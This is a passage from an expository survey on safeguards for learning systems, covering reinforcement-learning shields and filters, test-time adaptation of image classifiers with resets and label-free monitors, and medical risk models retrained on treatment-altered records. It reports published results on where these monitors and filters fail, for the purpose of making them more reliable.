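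Carr and colleagues tested whether removing the shield gradually works better than removing it suddenly. Their agents could not see their whole surroundings. In one maze task, the agent could sense only whether it was standing on a trap or the exit. The shield kept track of every place the agent might be and allowed an action only if it was safe from all of them.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, each of which could include at most one safety violation. Some lost their shield after 1,000 episodes. For others, the probability that the shield was active fell gradually from 1 to 0 after that point. The figures are averages over six tasks.

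| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

During training, the fading shield was still blocking some actions, which accounts for part of the difference. The figures after training are a better test, and gradual removal did far better on those too. Gradual removal lets the agent experience a few bad outcomes and learn from them while the shield still prevents most of the others. It did not eliminate violations, though, so it does not replace the guarantee.

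In this study, even agents that lost their shield suddenly ended up safer than agents that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Two differences probably explain this. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after losing the shield, while the Snake agents were tested immediately. Carr and colleagues' tasks also gave rewards so rarely that an unshielded agent often failed to learn the task at all. In one task, an unshielded agent moving at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time.

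Dependence can affect performance as well as safety. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that ran slightly outside the permitted area. A safety filter, which works like a shield for continuous commands, replaced each unsafe command with the nearest one it could certify as safe. They subtracted a penalty from the reward r according to the size of the correction:

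r − α‖proposed command − executed command‖².

With a weak penalty (α = 0.1), the drone scored an average of 213 out of 250 with the filter and 11 without it. With a strong penalty (α = 10), it averaged 211 either way, although its scores varied much more without the filter. The strong penalty therefore prevented the drop in average score, but the drone still needed the filter for safety, because every version broke the limits without it.

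### Errors that do not appear in the record

Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can hide an unsafe policy, and shields can do the same. With the shield on, the Snake agents had 906 wins under one training method and 913 under another. Someone who saw only those results would conclude that the policies were equally good. To see the difference, they would have to turn the shield off or check a log of what it blocked.

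This matters more for an agent that keeps learning. Suppose that after an update, the robot on the grid always proposes "down" instead of "right" from column 3. The shield replaces "down" with "right", so the robot takes the same path as before and collects the same reward. The change would show immediately in a log of proposed actions, but not in a log of executed actions.

This is harder with shields that give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, because the agent never proposes an unsafe action to log. Engineers would have to record which action the policy ranks highest before the shield removes the unsafe ones. This takes little extra work if the policy already scores every action, as many do.

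### Why dependence may not matter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent does not need to be safe without its filter, because the policy and the filter should be judged by how they perform together. The paper proves that the pair can perform as well as any safe policy.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter has two properties:

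- φ(s, a) is always safe
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The theorem has three parts. An agent that trains behind a perfect filter never fails, however it learns. A learning algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. If the learned policy scores within ε of the best possible score in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together score within ε of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

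The third part holds because the filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, and whatever an unsafe policy proposes, the filter executes the actions of some safe policy. The filtered environment therefore allows the same behaviours as the safe policies, with the same rewards, so the best score in it equals the best score of any safe policy.

For example, a robot that proposes "down" from column 3 but always moves right reaches the goal as quickly as one that proposes "right". The Snake results fit this argument too, since the agents trained with a shield did as well as the other agent while the shield was on.

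The theorem holds only if training starts in a safe state and the environment, rewards and filter stay the same. The same perfect filter must also be in place after training. An imperfect filter may be so strict that it rules out the best safe policy, or so lax that it lets the agent fail. The theorem describes the end of learning, not how long an agent takes to get there.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two driving tasks, five times each. A filter accepted an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and no run with the filter had a violation. The car's final scores matched or exceeded those of cars trained without a filter.

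The policy's dependence on its filter is therefore harmless as long as the filter stays in place and correct. But people can remove a filter by accident, for example by copying the policy into another product or restoring last month's weights without last month's filter, so engineers should save the policy and its filter together. A policy restored with a different but correct filter would still be safe, though it might perform badly until it adapted.

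### When the environment no longer fits the model

Suppose water freezes on the bottom-left cell of the grid. The robot can now slide from there onto the ice in column 2, so the cell no longer belongs in W. But the shield still uses the old model, so it allows the robot to enter the cell.

The problem gets worse after the robot first slides onto the ice, because the shield would no longer block any action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so any event the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, and every action after it counts as safe. This convention is reasonable in a proof, but a real system should treat such an event as an alarm and stop the robot or call a fallback controller.

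If the engineers had listed the bottom-left cell as possibly icy from the start, the shield would have kept the robot out of it. The robot would have lost the use of a cell that was harmless before the freeze, but the freeze would not have affected it. A shield can guarantee safety immediately after a change only if its model already allowed for that change. Several research groups have tried updating the model instead, which leaves the shield out of date for a time.

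### Re-estimating the probabilities

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) presents a shield for traffic lights. It can override the controller at a junction when the queues become unbalanced, but each override carries a penalty. The shield minimises a weighted average of the imbalance and the penalties, which requires knowing how likely different numbers of cars are to arrive.

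It estimates these probabilities from counts. After each observation of a situation, it multiplies every existing count for that situation by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count for what happened. In the tests λ was 0.3, so an observation had less than 3 per cent of its original weight after three more observations of the same situation. The estimates therefore respond quickly to change, but each depends on very little data.

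In one simulation, the share of traffic arriving on one road rose to 65 per cent after 500 seconds. The program computed its first new shield at 1,000 seconds and then another every 500 seconds. The shields eventually cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the fixed-timing controller. Shields that penalised overrides more heavily needed several updates before they began to intervene.

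The shield guarantees nothing about the real traffic between the change and the next update. It is optimal only for its estimated model, and Pranger and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can cause needless overrides that worsen both the queues and the controller's performance. A few minutes of poor control is tolerable for a traffic queue, which can clear later, but the same delay would be unacceptable for a shield meant to prevent collisions.

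### Learning the model in a fixed environment

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities as it learns. In most of the tests, a new shield replaced the old one every 1,000 episodes. The shield allowed an action if the estimated chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps was at least 95 per cent. If no action met that threshold, it allowed those within one percentage point of the safest.

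In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, unshielded agents' final policies were unsafe in 40 per cent of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to zero, but only when it looked far enough ahead. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer still allowed the dangerous road, and the rate stayed at 40 per cent.

During training, the agent bypassed the shield on one step in twenty and took a random action from the full list, which included actions the shield would have blocked. Over 100 steps, an agent is more than 99 per cent likely to take at least one random action. Brorholt and colleagues included these random actions because a cautious shield can otherwise stop the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe.

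They tested three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one gives a statistical guarantee with limited data. It puts an interval around each estimate so that, with a chosen level of confidence, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals. Their main experiments used another method, which usually gave narrower intervals but without this guarantee.

The method assumes that the environment does not change, so it guarantees nothing between a change and a repair. It may also take a long time to notice one, because it gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose a robot has crossed an icy cell 9,000 times and slipped on 1 per cent of crossings. The ice then gets worse, and the true figure becomes 10 per cent. After another 1,000 crossings, the estimate is

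(90 + 100) / 10,000 = 1.9 per cent.

A shield with a limit of 5 per cent would still allow the crossing. The statistical interval would not help, because after 10,000 observations it would be too narrow to include 10 per cent. If the shield gave old counts less weight over time, as the traffic shield does, with λ = 0.99, the estimate would be close to 10 per cent by then, but it would be less precise in periods when nothing changed.

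A new shield can also disrupt the agent. In several of the tasks, the agent's reward fell after an update and recovered as the policy adapted. A new shield effectively changes the agent's environment, which is why Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a fixed shield.

### Repairing the safety rule

Updating the model's probabilities is not enough if something happens that the model had ruled out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that rewrites the model and, if necessary, the rules.

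The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

A checker compares each new observation with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair program. The program first weakens the assumptions until they fit the observations, then tests whether any strategy could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it weakens the rules too, and computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run in high water only when there is no methane.

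Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the events observed so far and that some strategy can satisfy it, so the new shield can always offer an action. But the proof covers the repaired rules, which may be weaker than the original ones. In the mine, the system gave up part of its protection against flooding. That is probably the right choice, but a person should review it, which is easier because the system records each change in readable form.

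The proof does not cover the time between the violation and the repair. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the original guarantees may no longer hold then and that continuing with the old shield could soon cause a failure, so they pause the agent. This works in a simulator, where the water stops rising during the pause. In a real mine the water would keep rising, so the engineers would also need a fallback that stayed safe for as long as the repair might take, and repairs can be slow for large specifications.

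Agents trained under the original assumptions and were then tested in conditions that violated those assumptions. With a fixed shield that enforced both mine rules, the agents obeyed the repaired rules in every training run but in none of the test runs. With the adaptive shield, they obeyed them in both training and testing. In the second test, a submarine in the video game *Seaquest* began to use oxygen twice as fast once its supply had fallen to a certain level. The fixed shield failed again, but the adaptive one kept the submarine from running out of oxygen by dropping the requirement to reach some of the divers it was supposed to rescue.

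The mine test also illustrates that an agent's safety record can hide how much it depends on a shield. The agent with the adaptive shield had a perfect safety record in the test, but the shield had replaced 19 per cent of the agent's actions.

### Filters that are themselves learned

To build any of these shields, someone must describe the possible states and transitions, which is impractical for many robots. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method for computing a perfect filter becomes unworkable above about six continuous dimensions, and their simulated car had more than 40 observations. They therefore trained neural networks in a simulator to estimate how dangerous each state was and to act as a fallback.

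They used these networks in two filters. One relied only on the estimate of danger and let some violations through, although fewer than occurred when the car trained without a filter. The other, which had no violations, simulated the proposed action followed by the learned fallback's actions and accepted the proposal only if the car reached a safe stop. The simulation thus made up for errors in the networks, much as the decision module in the Black-Box Simplex Architecture makes up for an unverified fallback controller. This check depends on an accurate simulator, which a robot in an unfamiliar place may not have.

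Oh and colleagues trained the filter first, then kept it fixed while the policy learned. If the filter keeps learning alongside the policy, the proof that covers any policy no longer applies. The policy then determines the filter's training data, so a change in the policy can change the filter.

One likely result is that the filter forgets which actions are unsafe. Suppose it trains on the most recent 100,000 steps. Early on, one step in a hundred ends in a failure, so the filter has 1,000 examples of what to prevent. Once the policy and filter have improved, the rate may fall to one in 50,000, which leaves two examples. With further training, the filter could gradually start to allow unsafe actions again, and nobody would notice until the policy proposed one.

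FAITH, a method published in October 2026, stores old unsafe experience so that the filter does not forget it. Such a store has to be separate from the recent data, or new safe steps would push the old failures out. Engineers can also test each updated filter on a fixed set of known dangerous states, and reject the update if it misses any that the previous version caught.

Old failures can become misleading when the environment changes. If the ice on the grid melts, stored examples of slides will keep the robot off a cell that is now safe. This reduces performance somewhat but does no harm. A new hazard is a more serious problem, because the store contains no examples of it and the filter may have to learn from the first accident.

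## Image classifiers that adapt without labels

The shields in the previous section check each action against a model of the environment. An image classifier has no such model to be checked against, because nobody can write down rules for which photographs show a dog. Classifiers in use also rarely receive labels, the correct answers that people supply for training. A classifier that keeps learning without labels has to learn from its own answers, and a monitor has to judge it by a proxy such as its confidence.

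An image classifier trained on clear photographs often makes many more mistakes in fog or through a dusty lens. Test-time adaptation updates the deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, which lets it adjust to these conditions while in use. If adaptation goes wrong, the usual remedy is to roll the model back to an earlier version.

### How Tent learns from its own confidence

Much of the research builds on a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in *Tent* (2020). A classifier gives each class a probability p, and the entropy of a prediction measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

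H = −Σ p log p.

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each batch of images, Tent changes the model slightly to lower this entropy, which trains the model to be more confident.

Tent changes less than 1 per cent of the parameters. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring each internal signal to a standard average and spread, then multiply it by a scale and add a shift. Tent recalculates the average and spread from the current batch and adjusts the scales and shifts to reduce entropy. It adjusts the scales and shifts after the model has given its answers, so that change takes effect with the next batch.

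Wang and colleagues based Tent on their findings that a model's more confident predictions were more often correct and that heavier corruption made its predictions less confident. They tested Tent on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes and 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Tent's error rate was 44.0 per cent, against 49.9 per cent for a model that only recalculated the averages and spreads. Tent failed on one difficult task, reading house numbers in street photographs with a model trained on handwritten digits, where it raised the error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

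A model can trivially minimise entropy on a single image by putting all the probability on the class it already ranks highest. Tent guards against this by adjusting shared parameters on a whole batch, so that each change has to lower entropy across many images at once. However, the model can still reach zero entropy by answering "cat" to every image with complete confidence.

### How a wrong answer gains confidence

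Suppose a model has only two classes, cat and dog. Let z be its score for cat minus its score for dog, so that the probability of cat is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy then changes with z at the rate

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

The entropy falls as z moves away from zero in either direction, and its formula does not include the correct answer. Tent therefore tends to push each prediction further in the direction it already leans.

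A model might assign a 60 per cent probability of "cat" to a photograph of a dog. If Tent raises this to 90 per cent, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and the uncertainty, meaning one minus the highest probability, falls from 40 to 10 per cent. A monitor that flags any uncertainty above 30 per cent would catch the mistake before the update but miss it afterwards.

The damage can spread to other images because Tent adjusts parameters that all images share. In the table, a single shift adds the same amount to z for three photographs.

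| Shift | Photo 1 (dog) | Photo 2 (cat) | Photo 3 (dog) | Average uncertainty | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% cat | 82% cat | 57% dog | 34% | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 80% cat | 92% cat | 67% cat | 20% | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 97% cat | 99% cat | 94% cat | 4% | 1 of 3 |

The total entropy falls in every row of the table, so Tent's objective does not stop the shift from growing. The two photographs that lean towards "cat" outweigh the third, which changes from right to wrong. By the end, the model calls everything a cat with almost no uncertainty. This is a small example of collapse, where adaptation leaves a model less accurate than if it had never adapted.

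Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the same loss of a useful error signal in real models. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, they ran Tent on small images with one unchanging kind of noise. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tripled, rising steadily as the updates continued. Since the noise stayed the same, the learning must have caused the rise. In another test, they fixed the model and varied the corruption. The calibration error still fluctuated, so a change in the environment can also make confidence misleading.

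Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured how adaptation changes the confidence of a model that matches images to written class names. They looked only at images that the original and adapted models classified the same way, so accuracy on those images could not have changed. Four adaptation methods still raised average confidence by 9 to 30 percentage points.

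Their remedy is to keep an unadapted copy of the model as a reference. If adaptation has reduced the entropy of a prediction below the copy's entropy for the same image, the method flattens the probabilities until the entropies match. This needs no labels. It doesn't change the predicted class, so it improves the proxy signal without correcting any mistakes.

Nam and colleagues instead vary the style of an image inside the network, keep its content the same, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. This works less well on a collapsed model, which looks consistent because it gives the same answer to almost everything. They add a separate correction for that case, but acknowledge that such a model needs better adaptation rather than better calibration.

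### The RDumb benchmark of 2023

Early tests of Tent reset the model to its original weights before each new corruption, so they could not show what happened over a long deployment. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the longest comparable test. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one fades out as the other grows, as fog might turn to rain.

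They also controlled the difficulty by measuring an unadapted model's accuracy on each combination of corruptions, then choosing sequences that kept it near 34 per cent (easy), 17 per cent (medium) or 2 per cent (hard). The corruptions keep changing, but the images get no harder for the original model, so if an adapting model's accuracy falls below the original's, its learning caused the drop.

The table shows average accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. ETA refines Tent by skipping uncertain images and those too similar to images it has already processed. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps.

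| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.51% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

All the earlier methods that trained the model's weights, except EATA, collapsed on this classifier. EATA collapsed on a vision transformer, a different type of network, where it scored 38.5 per cent on the medium level, compared with 42.0 per cent without adaptation and 50.2 per cent for RDumb.

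The best evidence for resets is the comparison between ETA and RDumb, which differ only in that RDumb resets the model. On the medium level, resets raised accuracy from 1.1 to 38.9 per cent. On the older, shorter benchmark, ETA had scored 43.8 per cent and shown no sign of failing. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have deployed a model that later failed almost completely.

### Why so crude a rollback works

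The reset happens on a fixed schedule, however well the model is doing, and discards everything the model has learned since the previous reset. It works because the model learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the model spends about a fifth of each cycle improving and the rest near its best accuracy.

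The exact reset interval matters little within a fairly wide range. In the tests used to choose it, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4 per cent with one every 2,000, but 42.1 per cent with one every 125.

Resetting on a timer also removes the need to detect damage early. Even if the model becomes overconfident, the next reset still happens on schedule, so damage can build up for at most 1,000 steps. Press and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the size of the weights, which grows as Tent-like methods run, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

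The restored version performs poorly, since the original model scores only 17.3 per cent on the medium level. It suits the environment only in that it can quickly learn to do better.

Another common safeguard keeps a second copy of the model, called the teacher, which supplies the answers from which the first copy learns. The teacher's weights are usually a slow average of the learner's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × learner.

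With the usual β = 0.999, the original weights account for 37 per cent of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past versions of the learner, including their errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging delays collapse but does not prevent it. On Press and colleagues' benchmark, a simple learner scored 1.6 per cent with an averaged teacher and 27.2 per cent with a teacher frozen at the original weights. A model that never adapted scored 16.8 per cent.

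They then froze the teacher in four published methods and ran 40 long tests. Accuracy ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of the tests when the teacher was averaged, but in only three when it was frozen. Freezing the teacher also made some models less accurate. One method's accuracy on a long sequence fell from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent, because the averaged teacher had been working well there.

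### Monitoring errors without labels

A timer protects a classifier but gives its operators no information about whether it is still working. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for this purpose. It tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate over all the steps so far:

R̄(t) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t,

where R_k is the error rate of whichever version of the model was in use at step k. The alarm sounds when

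L(t) > U + tolerance.

L(t) is a cautious lower estimate of the running risk, and U is a cautious upper estimate of the original model's error rate on familiar data. In the tests, the tolerance was usually 5 percentage points, and the statistical guarantee limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20 per cent.

Calculating L(t) directly would require labels for the new images, so the monitor uses uncertainty instead. It flags an image if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The true error rate is then

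flagged − (flagged but right) + (unflagged but wrong).

Nobody can measure the last two terms without labels. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, on average over the steps so far,

(flagged but right, in use) ≤ (flagged but right, on familiar data) + (unflagged but wrong, in use).

Substituting this into the first expression shows that the error rate is at least

flagged in use − (flagged but right, on familiar data).

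For example, suppose the monitor flags 40 per cent of images in use, and 10 per cent of familiar images were flagged even though the classifier labelled them correctly. The classifier's error rate in use is then at least 30 per cent.

The assumption prevents false alarms, but it does not ensure that the monitor catches errors. When a model is overconfident, the monitor misses many of its mistakes. These missed mistakes make the assumption easier to satisfy, while the estimated error rate falls towards zero. In the cat and dog table, a threshold of 38 per cent would flag two photographs in the first row and none in the others, even though the model gets worse.

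The monitor therefore needs a new threshold after every update. Schirmer and colleagues keep 1,000 labelled images from the original data, run each new version of the model on them, and choose the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If Tent has halved the model's uncertainty on every image, the threshold can fall to match.

To test whether the monitor could detect a collapse, they caused one by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.00025 in the original ImageNet experiments. Within a few steps the model predicted the same class for every image, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. The labelled images probably explain why it worked. A collapsed model gets almost all of them wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly every image, both in that set and in use.

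The alarm also sounded within 25 steps under severe noise and stayed silent on ordinary images. But it missed severe failures in methods that adapt only the last layer. Rescaling that layer at every step leaves the model about equally uncertain about every image, so no uncertainty threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with a measure of how far an image lies from the nearest class's typical example, and the monitor's estimates became much tighter. Engineers who change the learning method may therefore need a new proxy signal as well as a new threshold.

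Operators can't check the assumption itself because they don't have labels for the images in use. It held in nearly all of the tests, for which the researchers had labels.

The other weakness is delay. Suppose a model normally has an error rate of 20 per cent and the limit is 25 per cent. If it works normally for 1,000 steps and then gets everything wrong, the running risk passes the limit 67 steps later. After 10,000 normal steps, it would take 667 steps. The induced collapse came near the start of a run, when the running average responds fastest. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm.

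The alarm does not identify the cause of the errors, but the labelled images can help. They never change, so if a new version of the model does worse on them, the cause is the change in the model. Some loss may be harmless, since a model that adapts to fog may get worse at clear photographs. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy prototype that used a fixed test set to check whether a classifier was forgetting. The prototype kept a reserved set of weights alongside the set that was learning, and replaced the reserved set only if the new one passed its tests. This resembles the staged upgrades of the 1995 Simplex design. The experiments covered only small images of rotated digits.

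Monitoring is simpler if the model stays fixed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use a model's estimate of its own uncertainty to generate many sets of predictions. They record how much these disagree with the model's usual predictions on familiar data, then raise an alarm if the disagreement on new data is unusually large. The recorded values stay valid because the model does not change, whereas a model that runs Tent would need new ones after every batch.

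### Resetting when predictions become concentrated

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, replace the timer with a signal that rises as a model collapses. It measures whether a whole batch leans towards a few classes. They average the model's raw scores over the batch, convert the averages into probabilities p̂, and calculate the concentration:

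C = Σ p̂ log p̂.

C is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from about −6.9, when the batch favours no class, to 0, when the whole batch is assigned to one class. In the cat and dog example, C rises from −0.66 in the first row to −0.13 in the last. Average uncertainty falls over the same rows, so a monitor that tracked uncertainty would have rated the model as increasingly trustworthy.

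The system resets when C exceeds its own running average, C̄. It restores only part of the network, starting from the output, because wrong labels tend to corrupt the last layers first. The share of layers it restores is

r = r₀ + λ(C − C̄),

up to a maximum of 1. For ResNet-50, r₀ is 0.5 and λ is 20. If C exceeds its average by 0.01, the system restores the last 70 per cent of the layers, and if the excess reaches 0.025, it restores all of them.

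Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy on the hardest level of Press and colleagues' benchmark. By their definition, high concentration is supposed to accompany low accuracy, so the correlation should be negative, and 0.88 is presumably its absolute value. They measured it on ETA, which collapses clearly on that level. The correlation might be weaker for a model that declines gradually.

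They also added their system to ROID, a stronger adaptation method that continually blends the learner with the original weights. On the hardest level, ROID alone classified 12.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 15.4 per cent when it was reset every 1,000 steps and 22.2 per cent with their full system. On the easy and medium levels, the full system beat timed resets by two to three percentage points.

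A further test compared only the rules for when and how to reset, using one run on the hardest level.

| Reset rule added to ROID | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never reset | 11.8% |
| Reset when confidence becomes extremely high | 5.3% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 14.1% |
| Reset when inputs differ greatly from the original data | 15.5% |
| Partial reset when predictions become concentrated | 19.4% |

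The confidence-based reset rule did worse than never resetting. One run cannot establish why, but the result is another reason to be wary of using confidence to decide when to reset a learner.

Concentration can also mislead, because a batch that really does contain mostly cats looks like the output of a collapsing model. The running average adjusts if this continues for long, and in one test a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift is a more serious problem, because the model's answers become almost random and C becomes unreliable. They therefore measure φ, the share of images on which the current and original models disagree, and update the running average more slowly when φ is high.

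Replacing the formula for this adjustment with either of two others cut accuracy on the hardest level from 21.4 per cent to 4.1 or 0.3 per cent, but hardly changed it on the easier levels. The adjustment also uses the original model as a reference in conditions where that model is right about 1 per cent of the time, so a disagreement between the original and adapted models gives little indication of which is wrong.

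*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) monitors the entropy of the predictions for sudden rises or falls. On shorter runs of a million images at the medium level, this raised RDumb's average accuracy from 41.6 to 44.2 per cent. A gradual decline would be harder to catch, because the running average that defines normal entropy would move with it. Mishra also warns that the signal may fail if some classes are much more common than others or if the model learns from many wrong answers.

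### What a reset costs

Lim and colleagues measured the immediate effect on ETA of timed resets at the hardest level. About 60 per cent of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40 per cent lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. On average, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Yet over the whole run, ETA scored 9.8 per cent with resets and 0.3 per cent without them. Someone who judged the resets by their immediate effect might well switch them off.

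With partial resets triggered by concentration, the share of harmful resets was almost the same, at 38 per cent, but their average loss fell to 2.5 points and the recovery time to 32 batches. Most of the benefit therefore came from smaller losses at each reset rather than from avoiding harmful resets.

Frequent full resets also prevent a model from accumulating what it learns. In one test, the same four corruptions returned 20 times. ROID's score rose from 35.3 per cent on the first visit to 38.0 per cent on the last. With timed resets, it rose only from 35.6 to 35.8 per cent, so the model gained almost nothing from earlier exposure to the corruptions. With Lim and colleagues' system, it rose from 35.7 to 43.0 per cent.

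Part of this improvement comes from a record of earlier weights, which the system uses after a reset to draw the most important weights back towards their earlier values. Without the record, accuracy still rose from 35.4 to 41.2 per cent. Mishra found that full resets worked better than partial ones, but Mishra's partial resets moved all the weights halfway back to their original values instead of restoring only the last layers.

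A record of past learning is useful only if it is sound. When Lim and colleagues deliberately delayed the resets, more damaged weights entered the record, and ETA's average accuracy on the returning corruptions fell to 28.3 per cent. It was 36.9 per cent with prompt resets and 35.9 per cent with neither resets nor a record. This is why the fourth recovery condition requires a version that was sound when it was saved.

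### What recovery relied on

In all these methods, learning cannot alter the saved copy of the original weights. Keeping this copy takes little storage, since adaptation changes only about 53,000 of ResNet-50's 25.5 million parameters. It serves as a version to restore, a frozen teacher and a reference for normal uncertainty. A complete reset must also clear anything else the method has accumulated, such as stored examples, running averages and the internal state of the training algorithm. This is fairly easy for a classifier but much harder for a language-model agent that has written notes and programs.

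Recovery also depended on labelled data, even where the learning did not. Press and colleagues used labelled images to choose the interval of 1,000 steps, and Lim and colleagues used part of a labelled run to choose their settings. These settings may not suit a different environment. On the standard schedule, timed resets raised ROID's accuracy on the hardest level from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. When Lim and colleagues varied how long each corruption lasted, timed resets slightly reduced it, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent.

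The labels were trustworthy because people had fixed them beforehand and the classifier's answers could not affect them. A medical model may lack this protection, because its predictions can change how doctors treat patients, which can change the outcomes later used as labels.

The benchmarks also left out the consequences of a mistake. Mistaking a dog for a cat doesn't change which images the classifier sees next, so the second recovery condition, a recoverable state, holds automatically. If the same classifier guided a car, a timed reset could come far too late, because 1,000 steps of 64 images last about 36 minutes at 30 images a second.

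## Medical prediction models retrained on the care they have changed

Many hospitals use models that estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, so that doctors can act early. Unlike the image classifiers in the previous section, these models receive labels, because the hospital eventually records what happened to each patient. But when doctors act on a warning and the treatment succeeds, a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated is labelled as one who did not.

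Suppose 100 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. A model flags 80 of them, along with 20 patients who would have been fine. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of them from deteriorating. Of the model's 100 alarms, 80 were correct, but the records contain only 40 flagged patients who deteriorated, so the alarms appear to have been correct 40 per cent of the time. The model also appears to have missed a larger share of cases than it did. It caught 80 per cent of the patients in danger, but the records list 60 deteriorations, of which it flagged 40, or 67 per cent.

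If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a risk of 40 per cent, instead of 80, for patients like the 100 flagged earlier. That is correct for patients who will be treated, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 80 per cent. If the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent, it will not treat the next 100 such patients, and 80 of them will deteriorate instead of 40. A third version trained only on those newer records would predict 80 per cent again, and the cycle would restart.

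The first version's success spoiled the training data for the second, even though the patients, the disease and the available treatments had not changed. It also made the hospital's monitoring misleading, since anyone who counted false alarms would conclude that the model had got much worse. The hospital might then retrain the model to fix this apparent decline, which would actually make it worse.

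### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues call such a change in the record a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; final study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023). They simulated its effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. Their main models used 12 hours of data on each patient to predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

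The researchers simulated doctors acting on these predictions by changing labels in the old records. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome, from 5 to 75 per cent. In the example above, this share is 50 per cent, because treatment saved 40 of the 80 patients whom the model correctly flagged.

To simulate retraining, they divided the records into ten successive periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, changed some labels in the next as if the model had been in use, retrained it and repeated the process. After each update, they set the alarm threshold so that the model flagged 90 per cent of the patients who died. The damage therefore appeared mainly as a fall in specificity, the share of survivors the model left unflagged.

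When only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Averaged over all the rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a patient, and to 0.41 when half did. Retrained models therefore performed worse when the earlier model's warnings had saved more patients. They also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example.

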